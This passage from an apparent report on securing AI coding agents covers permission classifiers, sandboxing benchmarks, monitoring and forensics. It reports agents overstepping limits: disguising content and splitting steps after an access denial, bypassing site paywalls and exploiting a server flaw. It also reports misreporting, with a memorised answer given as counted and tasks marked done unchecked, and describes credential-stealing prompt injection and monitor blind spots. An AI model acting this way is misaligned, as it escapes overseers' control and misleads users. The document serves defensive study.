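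The first check alone would catch about 93 of the 100 harmful actions but block nearly 8,500 harmless ones, for a precision of about 1%. With the second check added, the monitor would miss ten more harmful actions but avoid about 8,100 false blocks.

A precision of 17% would burden analysts reading alerts, but it matters less here because a false block usually just makes the agent try something else. However, the 0.4% false block rate is per harmless action, and sessions are long. If errors were independent, a session with 100 harmless actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one false block.

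### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on requests whose limits were deliberately unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts that ask the agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts vary in how specific the request is, how many items it could cover and how much damage a mistake would do. For each prompt, the researchers decided in advance which items the user had authorised the agent to touch. For example, a user might ask to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when jobs with very similar names belong to other people.

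Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model compared each action with the fixed list, and its results matched a human checker's on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% |
| File edits in the project folder | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% |
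| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% |

Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits that the classifier never received, because auto mode puts edits inside the project in tier 2. The benchmark kept its lists of jobs and of stored files as ordinary files in the project folder, so when the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the list directly. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as evasion, since the agent was using the most natural tool it had left.

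This part of the result depends on how they built the test. Editing a list on a laptop wouldn't delete a file from a real cloud store. But many teams define their servers and permissions in project files that take effect on deployment, and an unreviewed edit to those files could do similar harm. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable gap. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that checks only actions reaching outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review, and the reviewer refused seven of the other 720.

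Even without the file edits, auto mode missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions. It also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it reviewed, so it was slightly more likely to block an authorised action than an unauthorised one. Its accuracy varied by task. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 47% of unauthorised actions and 11% of authorised ones, which is much better than chance. When the agent was restarting services, auto mode often blocked authorised restarts on live systems.

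Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier responds more to a command's scope than to whose property it affects. A command that deletes a single branch belonging to a colleague looks routine, while one that deletes ten branches looks alarming even if the user asked for all ten. To do better, the classifier would need information about who owns each branch, which is often in the output that the harness removes.

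Some of the false blocks may reflect disagreements about policy. One set of prompts gives only a hint that a job "could use attention". The benchmark counts this as permission to cancel the job, but it might not count under Anthropic's instructions.

The 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% measure different things. Anthropic calculated the 17% from 52 selected actions that people had already recognised as overeager, although Ji and colleagues call it a rate on production traffic. The 81.0% comes from AmPermBench, where authorised and unauthorised items are close neighbours, and it includes edits that the classifier never reviewed. Neither figure estimates the share of unauthorised actions that auto mode misses in ordinary use. Together they suggest that auto mode does much worse when authorisation depends on the exact limits of a request, which fits Anthropic's own account of its misses. The AmPermBench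 test used the April classifier, so it doesn't cover the changes Anthropic described in August.

### Human reviewers compared with the classifier

A classifier that misses many harmful actions may still do better than a person who has to approve every action. In August, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who used Claude Code in a prepared environment. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the prompt's text had changed.

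The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved, and missed only six that they refused. Having a person check as well would therefore have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

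This is good evidence that people stop reading permission prompts, but weaker evidence about how well developers protect their own work, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The task also suited the classifier, because a clearly dangerous command that appears from nowhere probably has no earlier message that seems to approve it. Misreading such messages caused most of the misses Anthropic had examined in March. The 89% therefore doesn't replace the March figure of 83% for real overeager actions. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands either side refused during the study.

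In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A language model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the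 flagged auto mode sessions.

Users chose their own mode, so this comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference. People who kept manual approval may, for example, have been working on riskier systems or using different models.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 63 in each did serious unrequested harm, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions flagged in each mode.

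The scoring could favour auto mode too. The auto mode classifier most often errs in judging whether the user asked for an action. If the scoring model makes the same mistakes, it will count some of auto mode's misses as actions the user requested, and the 2.4% will exclude them.

### Commands that hide what they do

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests against deliberate attackers. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode succeeded. Only 0.09% succeeded on average even with permission checks turned off, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds.

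Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A user asks the agent to run a software package's tests, and the package's instructions say to download some model files first. The command given for the download looks harmless, but it installs a second package that steals data.

*Shall We Approve?* proposes a remedy that resembles dynamic analysis. Its system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated workspace) and runs each proposed command in the container with the network cut off. Caper records what the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the snapshot.

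The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the harmless versions. Without a report of the command's effects, the same language model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, because it couldn't tell them from the dangerous ones.

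They also ran the agent inside Claude Code, first with auto mode and then with Caper instead. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. Both used an OpenAI model to review the commands, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells.

Observing effects solves only part of the problem. In these tasks the hidden damage was always wrong, and Caper's reviewer did best when it was given the command and its effects but not the user's request. On a broader set of 682 tasks, which included agents' mistakes and requests that were dangerous in themselves, replacing auto mode with Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. Like a malware sandbox, Caper can also miss code that detects the test run or waits to act.

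### Reviewing sessions afterwards

A monitor that runs after the agent has acted can take more time and use more evidence. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI runs on its own employees' agents. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It receives the whole conversation, including command output and the agent's written reasoning, and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules. It gives each suspicious session a category and a severity, and people investigate those sessions.

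By March 2026 the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations had triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI's staff were testing the monitor. None had triggered an alert of the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised such behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real sessions. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but a person had already noticed those cases, a limitation that also applies to Anthropic's 52 actions. Outsiders can't check either company's figures because, as Lim and Neo point out, the session data is private.

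One case shows why it helps to have the whole session. An agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It then switched to a method that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour. Rewording them made similar incidents less frequent but didn't end them. An analyst who had only the list of commands would have had good reason to suspect an intruder and would not have found the cause.

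A review after the session can't prevent anything that happened during it. If an agent leaks a password in the first minute of a six-hour session, the alert may arrive more than six hours later. OpenAI hopes to shorten the delay and eventually check actions before they run.

Anthropic's classifier ignores the agent's reasoning so that the agent can't argue its way past a block, while OpenAI's monitor reads it for signs of intent that the actions don't reveal. Anthropic regards the approaches as complementary, since a model may hide its reasoning and still take an action that breaks a rule, or plan something harmful while its actions look innocent. But visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal, according to the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 tests, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

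Security vendors, including CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, now sell "AI detection and response" products, which they say can detect attacks on AI systems and misuse of them in real time. A buyer could ask for a product's miss rate on overeager actions as well as on attacks, because Anthropic's classifier missed overeager actions at three times the rate it missed synthetic data leaks.

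## What does least privilege prevent, and what does it cost?

A monitor that has to judge whether the user authorised an action will sometimes be wrong. An organisation can avoid some of those judgements by never giving the agent the access such actions need. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. According to the paper, the principle mainly limits the damage from "an accident or error", so it was never only a defence against attackers.

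Least privilege doesn't depend on judging a process's intent, because the operating system checks only which account made the request and what that account may do. A process that can't open a file of SSH keys can't leak them, whether it is following an attacker's instructions or has misread a path.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request would find no mismatch, because the request came from the user. Least privilege would have prevented this, either by blocking the outside address or by hiding the credentials file.

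Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended starting with no access and listing what to allow. If someone forgets to list a folder that the agent needs, the work fails and the developer soon complains. If the list instead names what to forbid, the agent can still open any folder left off it, and the gap may go unnoticed.

### Four limits for a coding agent

An unprivileged account has no administrator rights and no way to obtain them. An agent using one can't install system-wide software, change the firewall or read other users' private files. These limits protect little if the agent uses the developer's own account, since most of what is worth protecting on a laptop belongs to the developer. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends giving the agent and everything it starts a separate account where possible.

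Making system files read-only stops the agent from replacing system programs. Most sandboxes go further and let the agent write only to the project folder and a few temporary ones. That limit would have blocked the automatic launchers on the Mac that Elastic investigated, because macOS keeps launcher files outside those folders. NVIDIA also recommends locking the agent's own configuration files, even inside the project, since an agent that can edit its permission rules can widen its own access. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code restricts writing and network connections but allows reading, so a team has to hide keys and passwords separately.

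A network allow-list is a list of domains that the agent may contact. All the agent's traffic passes through a proxy, an intermediary program that blocks every other destination. This stops the agent from sending files to a stranger's server or opening a tunnel to the public internet. The list is imprecise, because allowing a domain allows everything it offers, including uploads to other people's accounts. Anthropic now treats each entry as a grant of capabilities, not just a permitted destination.

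Narrow, short-lived credentials limit what the agent can do on other computers, where the local sandbox has no effect. A token might give access to one code repository for an hour. Anthropic's incident log describes an agent that went looking for other access tokens, and under this limit it would have found none. NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only what the current task requires, ideally through a broker, a service that issues temporary tokens on demand. A short lifetime makes a stolen token less useful later, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong thing while the token is valid.

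The four limits depend on each other. Cohen and Fogel (2026) argue in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* that a virtual machine with cloud credentials inside it is not meaningfully safer than a weaker container with the same credentials. They compared 14 sandbox products for the security vendor Pillar and note that several released agents have had exploitable gaps in their isolation. Sandboxes also fill up with old code, downloaded packages and forgotten credentials, so NVIDIA advises destroying and rebuilding them regularly, or after every task.

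Limits can also save people work. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents fixed boundaries as a replacement for asking permission before each command. Anthropic's users had been approving about 93% of permission prompts, and the sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. This leaves people with more attention for the remaining prompts, though it is not evidence that agents take fewer harmful actions.

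### Why child processes must inherit the limits

A permission rule in the harness applies to the command the model requests. That command may start other programs, which may start more, and the harness checks none of them. NVIDIA considers such controls insufficient because, after passing control to another program, the harness can't observe or restrict what that program does.

When a sandboxed process starts another, the operating system gives the new process the same account and restrictions, and the new process can't remove them. If an agent runs a build command and the project's build script tries to overwrite a system file, the write fails, even though neither the harness nor the model had inspected the script. Saltzer and Schroeder called the underlying requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every object.

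A process inherits the sandbox's restrictions only if it starts inside the sandbox. An agent that can ask a scheduler or container service outside the sandbox to run something can therefore start a process with that service's access. Many products also sandbox only shell commands, so their file-editing tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at certain moments) run outside the sandbox.

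Anthropic moved the Cowork agent's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit there and broke when the machine updated, and because some needed to communicate with programs on the user's computer. Administrators now have to decide which of these servers to trust, as they would for any other software a user installs.

### What Boundary-Bench measured

Restrictions can also stop an agent from doing its job. In August 2026, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, published Boundary-Bench, which measures how much. They took the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing set of command-line jobs such as compiling software and configuring servers. Twelve pairs of model and harness attempted each task three times under each of three policies, for 9,612 runs in all:

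- **No limits:** the agent runs as root, the Linux administrator account, with an open network and a writable disk.
- **Ordinary account:** the agent loses root and can't get it back, but network and file access are otherwise unchanged.
- **Strict:** the agent also has an allow-list of 205 domains that developers commonly use, can write only to its workspace and a few other folders, and loses the remaining ways to gain special privileges.

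The operating system enforced the limits, and tests before each run confirmed that they worked. Nobody told the agents about the limits, and a blocked action produced an ordinary error, such as a web server's "403 Forbidden".

| Model | Harness | Success, no limits | Success, ordinary account | Success, strict | Change in cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
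| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Kimi K3 | Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
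| GLM-5.2 | Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |
| MiniMax M3 | Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |

Under the strict policy, every pair of model and coding agent succeeded less often and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose the most, by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success, 18.3 points, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase, 16.0%. Each pair attempted each task only three times, so small differences between pairs mean little. The results also depend on the coding agent and not just the model. Luna's success rate without privilege limits fell from 71.9% to 34.5% when Davidovich and colleagues moved it from Codex to Grok Build.

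Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks became impossible. Six explicitly require writing to a location the policy makes read-only, for example by installing a program in a system folder. The seventh requires a particular file from Hugging Face, which is not on the allow-list. Across the other 82 tasks, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, with losses of 2.4 to 13.5 percentage points for individual pairs.

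Most of that fall came from removing root access. Success on the 82 tasks fell to 66.9% with an ordinary account, and the rest of the strict policy lowered it by only another 1.8 points, which could be partly chance. Agents on laptops usually run under an ordinary account already, so tightening their access further may reduce their success by less than the headline figures. Organisations should still expect to pay more, because costs kept rising between the ordinary account and the strict policy.

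The losses were also fairly predictable. Terminal-Bench includes a worked solution for every task. For 50 of the 82 tasks, that solution still ran under the strict policy, and the agents' success rate on those tasks barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. Davidovich and colleagues had to write new, compliant solutions for the other 32. On those tasks, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was 2.59 times as high as without limits. A company could make a similar forecast by running its existing build and set-up scripts under a proposed policy before applying it to agents.

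The worked solutions for 36 tasks download material from a total of 30 domains, 21 of which were not on the allow-list. The network limits alone still made only one task impossible, because the same material, or an equivalent, was usually available from an allowed domain.

Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the limits, not how much security they provide. Their list allows GitHub Gist, for example, so it would not by itself have stopped the agent in Anthropic's log that prepared to post a script there.

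### What agents do after a refusal

On the 82 solvable tasks, the agents rarely gave up, stopping early in 2.4% of runs without limits and 2.7% under the strict policy. The share of runs that timed out rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Successful runs also took longer and used 26% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

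To find the source of the extra cost, Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs of Luna with Codex under the strict policy, 100 on compiling a specialised C compiler and 100 on training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. Success stayed at 84% on the compiler but fell from 90% to 29% on the classifier. In 97% of cases, the extra cost came from working around a blocked route, by compiling tools from source code or finding replacement data. These results cover only Luna with Codex on two tasks, and other models may react differently.

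Davidovich and colleagues also counted blocked actions in the 2,051 strict-policy runs that had complete records. About a third had at least one. Runs with any blocked network requests averaged 10.5 of them, and one run had 171. By a rough estimate, 62% of the blocked network requests were repeat attempts to reach a destination that the proxy had already blocked in the same run. Package installers may have made some of these repeat attempts, since they retry failed downloads automatically. No run repeated an identical file write or privileged operation after the operating system blocked it.

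A burst of refused connections is therefore weak evidence of an attacker, as is the switching between download tools that Sophos observed. The refusals also did not make the agents look more suspicious to the model providers. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own safety classifiers on requests, which intervened in 28 runs without limits, 41 with an ordinary account and 29 under the strict policy. The interventions varied with the subject of the task and affected security exercises most.

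Least privilege can cause problems that the success rate doesn't measure. In one statistics task, the agent installed the necessary software in a private folder in all 36 runs under the strict policy. The numerical results were correct in 34 of those runs, but a new session couldn't find the software, so anyone else rerunning the analysis would first have had to find out where the agent had put it.

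Refusals can also lead to unsupported answers. The impossible Hugging Face task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, and in 13 strict-policy runs the agent gave the right number. In the run that Davidovich and colleagues describe, the agent had never obtained the dataset and may have memorised the answer during training. A user would have had no reason to suspect that the agent hadn't counted the tokens.

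An agent told about the limits in advance might have wasted less effort, but Boundary-Bench did not test this. A written description of the policy could save money, although it would not replace enforcement.

### When a workaround becomes an evasion

An agent that can't install a program system-wide can legitimately install it in the project folder, because this uses only the access it was given and leaves the system folders protected. If it finds an administrator's password and uses that to finish the system-wide installation, it has bypassed the restriction. Boundary-Bench does not distinguish between these cases. It records whether the agent finished the task and how much that cost, and it relies on the operating system to block everything the policy forbids.

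Whether a workaround is acceptable can depend on why the restriction exists. One of the tasks needs a language model's weights from Hugging Face. Davidovich and colleagues showed that it could still be solved by downloading identical weights from GitHub, which the policy allowed. If Hugging Face was missing from the list only because nobody thought to add it, this is a sensible alternative. If the company had blocked it to keep unreviewed models off its machines, the same download follows the rule but defeats its purpose. The agent gets the same error either way, so it can't tell which case it is in. Sending a reason with the refusal, as Claude Code's auto mode does, at least gives the agent some information about why it was blocked.

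Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes clearer evasions. During tests and internal use, Claude reached data that websites had placed behind an access token or a fee. It also bypassed limits in its own tool for fetching web pages, submitted sensitive forms it should not have submitted, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and considers the behaviour much less severe than the intrusions it disclosed in July and September.

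A user's sandbox offers only partial protection in such cases. If a website is on the allow-list, the proxy lets the agent connect to it and cannot identify which pages the owner meant to restrict. The limits on the fetching tool were weak because they applied only to that tool, whereas a limit on the network applies to every program in the sandbox. According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic responded with a much broader restriction, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

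### Damage within the access a task needs

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate records from its customer database. The security team has applied all four limits. The agent runs under its own account, can write only to its workspace, and can connect only to the database server. Its credential lasts one hour and allows it to read and delete rows only in the customer table.

The agent treats two records as duplicates if the name and address match, and deletes 3,000 rows. In 150 cases the two records belong to different people, such as a father and son with the same name who live together. Every deletion is within the agent's permissions, so nothing blocks it or raises an alert.

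The limits still achieved something. The agent could not have damaged the orders table, copied the customer list to an outside server or kept its access after the hour was up. But they could not prevent the 150 wrong deletions, for a reason that Qu and colleagues' notation makes clear. If *A* is the set of actions that the user authorised and *P* is the set that the permissions allow, the agent can finish the task only if

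A ⊆ P

and the unauthorised actions still open to it are those in P \ A, meaning everything in *P* that is not in *A*. Least privilege makes *P* smaller. It can't make *P* equal to *A* here, because a database permission can refer to a table or to rows that meet a fixed condition, but not to "records that really are duplicates". Anyone who could write that condition exactly would hardly need the agent.

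Cohen and Fogel point out that isolation protects the host computer from the sandbox but does not protect what is inside the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in Cowork, where a compromised agent could still damage the folder the user has shared with it. NVIDIA's guidance, which is mainly about prompt injection, lets the agent read and write most of the workspace without approval and leaves the user to deal with inaccurate output.

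The team could reduce *P* further by giving the agent read-only access, so that it can only propose deletions. Anthropic notes that an organisation can deploy an agent with read-only database access much more widely than one that can change live data. A person then has to decide on the deletions and carry them out, which takes time, and that person may not check all 3,000.

Cowork also has a setting that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. A database can do something similar by marking rows as inactive instead of removing them. That would have preserved the 150 customer records. It would not have helped if the agent had merged the father's and son's records and overwritten one telephone number with the other, because overwriting can destroy information without deleting a row.

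### Making mistakes reversible

If permissions can't exclude every harmful action, the team can at least make the harm easy to undo. This matters more for agents than for malware. A defender wants none of malware's changes and can try to deny it all access, but the company wants most of the agent's 2,850 correct deletions and has to grant access that also permits the wrong ones.

Undoing an agent's mistake is usually simpler than recovering from an intrusion, because the security team can normally keep the machine and reverse one set of changes. After an intrusion, the team often can't trust the machine and rebuilds it, and no backup can make stolen data secret again. A prompt injection calls for the same suspicion as an intrusion.

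Backups protect data only if the agent's credentials can't delete them. Ransomware operators look for backups because a victim who can restore the data has less reason to pay. An overeager agent might delete old snapshots just to free disk space. Storing backups under a separate account protects against both. Restoring a whole backup can also lose data, because going back to last night's copy would discard today's new customer records. To restore only the 150 missing rows, the team needs a list of what the agent deleted.

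Version control does this well for source code because it records each saved change separately, but it protects only what someone has committed (saved to the project's history). It would probably not have preserved the database credentials that Claude Code deleted in Qu and colleagues' test, because developers deliberately keep credentials out of version control. Committing all work before a session starts is an easy precaution. The shared server should also reject attempts to overwrite its history, or an agent could damage the record the team would use to recover.

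Staging a change means preparing it somewhere harmless and applying it only after a check. The agent could clean a copy of the customer table, and a person or a program could compare the copy with the original before the live data changes. A simple comparison might reveal that 150 of the supposed duplicates have different dates of birth. Many databases can also group changes into a transaction, which they apply or cancel as a whole. Caper automates much the same process for files by running commands in a container and keeping or discarding the result.

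Staging is a form of what Saltzer and Schroeder called separation of privilege. If an action requires two keys held by different people or programs, no single accident or deception is enough to cause the damage. Here the agent can propose a change, but a different person or program has to apply it. But the check has to be one that people will carry out. A reviewer who receives a list of 3,000 rows will probably skim it, as users do with permission prompts. A count, a random sample and a list of the doubtful cases would be more useful.

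All these safeguards depend on someone noticing the mistake in time, and Zhong and colleagues found that the agent often doesn't. The company may not learn about a missing customer record until the customer complains about an invoice weeks later, so it needs to keep its backups longer than such mistakes usually take to surface.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email, making a payment, publishing a password or submitting a form to a government agency. Backups don't help here, so the team has to prevent these actions by withholding access or requiring a person's approval each time. NVIDIA advises against saving such approvals for reuse, because one legitimate exception could permit a harmful action later.

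## Can investigators reconstruct what an agent did and why?

A team that restores 150 wrongly deleted customer records also needs to know why the agent deleted them, or the next clean-up may delete them again. Malware investigators usually ask how the intruder got in, what they touched and who sent them. A coding agent is usually there because an employee installed it, so the harder question is whether each action came from the user's request, the agent's own choice, or outside text that the agent read while working.

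*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) calls this an attribution problem, in which investigators compare what the agent did with what the user requested, knew or intended. The answer determines the remedy. If the user asked for a deletion, the team needs to talk to the user. If the agent chose it, the team might narrow the agent's permissions. If a web page prompted it, the team has an attacker to look for, and other agents may have read the same page.

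### What an agent leaves on a disk

Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs commands, manages files and exchanges messages with its user through services such as Telegram. It has the same loop of model, harness and tools as a coding agent, though coding isn't its main purpose.

Researchers installed the agent on a virtual machine and copied the whole disk. Then they performed one action, copied the disk again and compared the two images, repeating this for each further action. Software listed every file that the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed, and a filter removed the operating system's background activity. The researchers could then check each file's contents against what they had asked the agent to do.

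Nearly everything was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory, including the agent's settings, older copies of those settings, login details for messaging services, notes about the user, scheduled jobs and session transcripts. Comparing the older copies of the settings often shows roughly when someone widened the agent's permissions.

The transcripts were the richest source, partly because they include the model's reasoning where the provider returns it. Deleting a session only renames its transcript, so the contents survive. OpenClaw routinely deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, however, so an investigator who starts two days after an incident may have a transcript but no log to check it against.

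A transcript can also mislead a careful reader. In a subagent's transcript, OpenClaw labels the main agent's instruction as a message from the user. With some models, OpenClaw also hides the reasoning and tool details from the user while saving them to disk. An entry in the transcript therefore doesn't prove the user knew about it.

### Five kinds of evidence

Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five "planes":

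- **Reasoning and cognition:** the model's written reasoning and any change of model during the session.
- **Identity and configuration:** the settings, standing instructions, tools and permissions.
- **Knowledge and recall:** what the agent had saved about its user and earlier work.
- **Communication:** who exchanged messages with the agent, and through which service.
- **Actions and effects:** tool calls, scheduled jobs and work handed to subagents.

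Gruber and Hilgert tested the scheme on published lists of the traces left by two other systems, the ChatGPT mobile app and AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents. All the AI-specific traces fitted, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the categories are broad and the researchers did not examine either system themselves.

The empty categories are more informative. The ChatGPT app left almost nothing under reasoning or actions, as expected of a chat program. AutoGen does act, but the earlier investigators recovered nothing usable in either category. They hadn't treated reasoning or structured records of actions as evidence to look for, and AutoGen's runtime logging had been deprecated. A checklist would at least have made the gap obvious.

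Records from large hosted services have gaps too. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected records of 635,886 agent sessions that ran on GitHub's cloud platform. They also collected the session logs, because a pull request shows the code an agent changed but not which files it read or which commands it ran. The session records did not name the model in 25.3% of cases and often lacked the text that had triggered the session, which an investigator would have to find in the log instead. That text may be the most important evidence for attribution because it contains the user's request.

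### Why a replay may give a different result

A malware analyst who doubts an account of an incident can run the sample again, but an agent may act differently when rerun. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every setting they could control, and OpenClaw's behavior still varied between runs. When they asked for a reminder, it might create a scheduled job or edit a file of tasks that it checks periodically. An investigator who searched only the scheduled jobs would miss a reminder stored in that file.

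The paper attributes the variation between runs to randomness in the model's choice of words, changes in the prompt as the agent's notes and project files change, and different answers from outside services. OpenClaw also doesn't save the complete prompt, so nobody can rebuild it exactly. The program's ordinary files, such as its settings and folder layout, were the same in every run, but what the model generated differed, including its reasoning, choice of tools and notes.

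If an agent deleted a directory during an incident but doesn't delete it in a replay, the agent could still be responsible for the original deletion. Even if it deletes the directory again, the cause may not be the same.

Investigators learn more by running many replays with and without a single change. Suppose the agent deletes the directory in 18 of 20 replays when its prompt includes a certain web page, and in 1 of 20 when it doesn't. The page very probably makes deletion more likely, but the agent might have deleted the directory in the original incident even without it. Anthropic used this method on its own incidents, but it works only while investigators have access to the same model.

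### One deleted directory

Suppose a developer, Ana, asks a coding agent to clear a project's build cache. That afternoon she finds that a folder of survey data is missing.

EDR telemetry shows that at 14:32 the agent's harness started a shell, which deleted the folder by running `rm -rf /home/ana/survey` under Ana's account. The record would look the same whether Ana had asked for the deletion, the agent had decided on it, or the agent had followed instructions on a web page.

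According to the transcript, the only thing Ana asked the agent to delete was the build cache. The agent then requested a command that loaded the project's settings file and ran `rm -rf "$CACHE_DIR"`. The shell replaces the variable `$CACHE_DIR` with its stored value, which the settings file had set to `/home/ana/survey`. The agent probably didn't know it was deleting the survey data.

The investigator now needs to know who put that value in the file. If Ana mistyped it a year ago, this was an accident that the agent could have prevented by checking the path. If the file came with a project template she downloaded that morning, someone may have planted the value. The file's version control history might show which happened.

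The two records in this example describe the same event but are worded differently. When records do conflict, telemetry is usually better evidence of what happened on the machine, because the sensor works independently of the agent. A conflict can have several ordinary causes to rule out before suspecting tampering.

| Conflict | Ordinary explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry shows a deletion that the transcript lacks | A script the agent started did it; Ana or another program did it; a crash lost part of the transcript | The process tree, and what the agent was running at the time |
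| The transcript shows a deletion that telemetry lacks | The harness refused the command; the command failed; it ran in a virtual machine or on another computer | The result recorded after the command, and whether the folder still exists |
| The records name different folders | The shell replaced a variable; the command ran in a different working folder | The full path and the working folder |

Investigators can mistake failed requests for completed actions. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real sessions of the Copilot agent in the VS Code editor, all from the first author's workstation. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 never succeeded. An investigator who read only the requests would report 40 edits that did not happen.

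An agent's statement that it has finished is even weaker evidence. In the same sessions, the agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files for them. For 186 of these, Khan and Kumar K S found no test or other check between the last edit and when the agent marked the item complete.

Sometimes the records will not support a full explanation, and an investigator can conclude only that the agent's process deleted the folder for unknown reasons. Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent or, in cases like this, indeterminate. Their scheme has no separate class for actions prompted by outside text, so an investigator of coding agents would need to add one.

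### Can the agent alter its own record?

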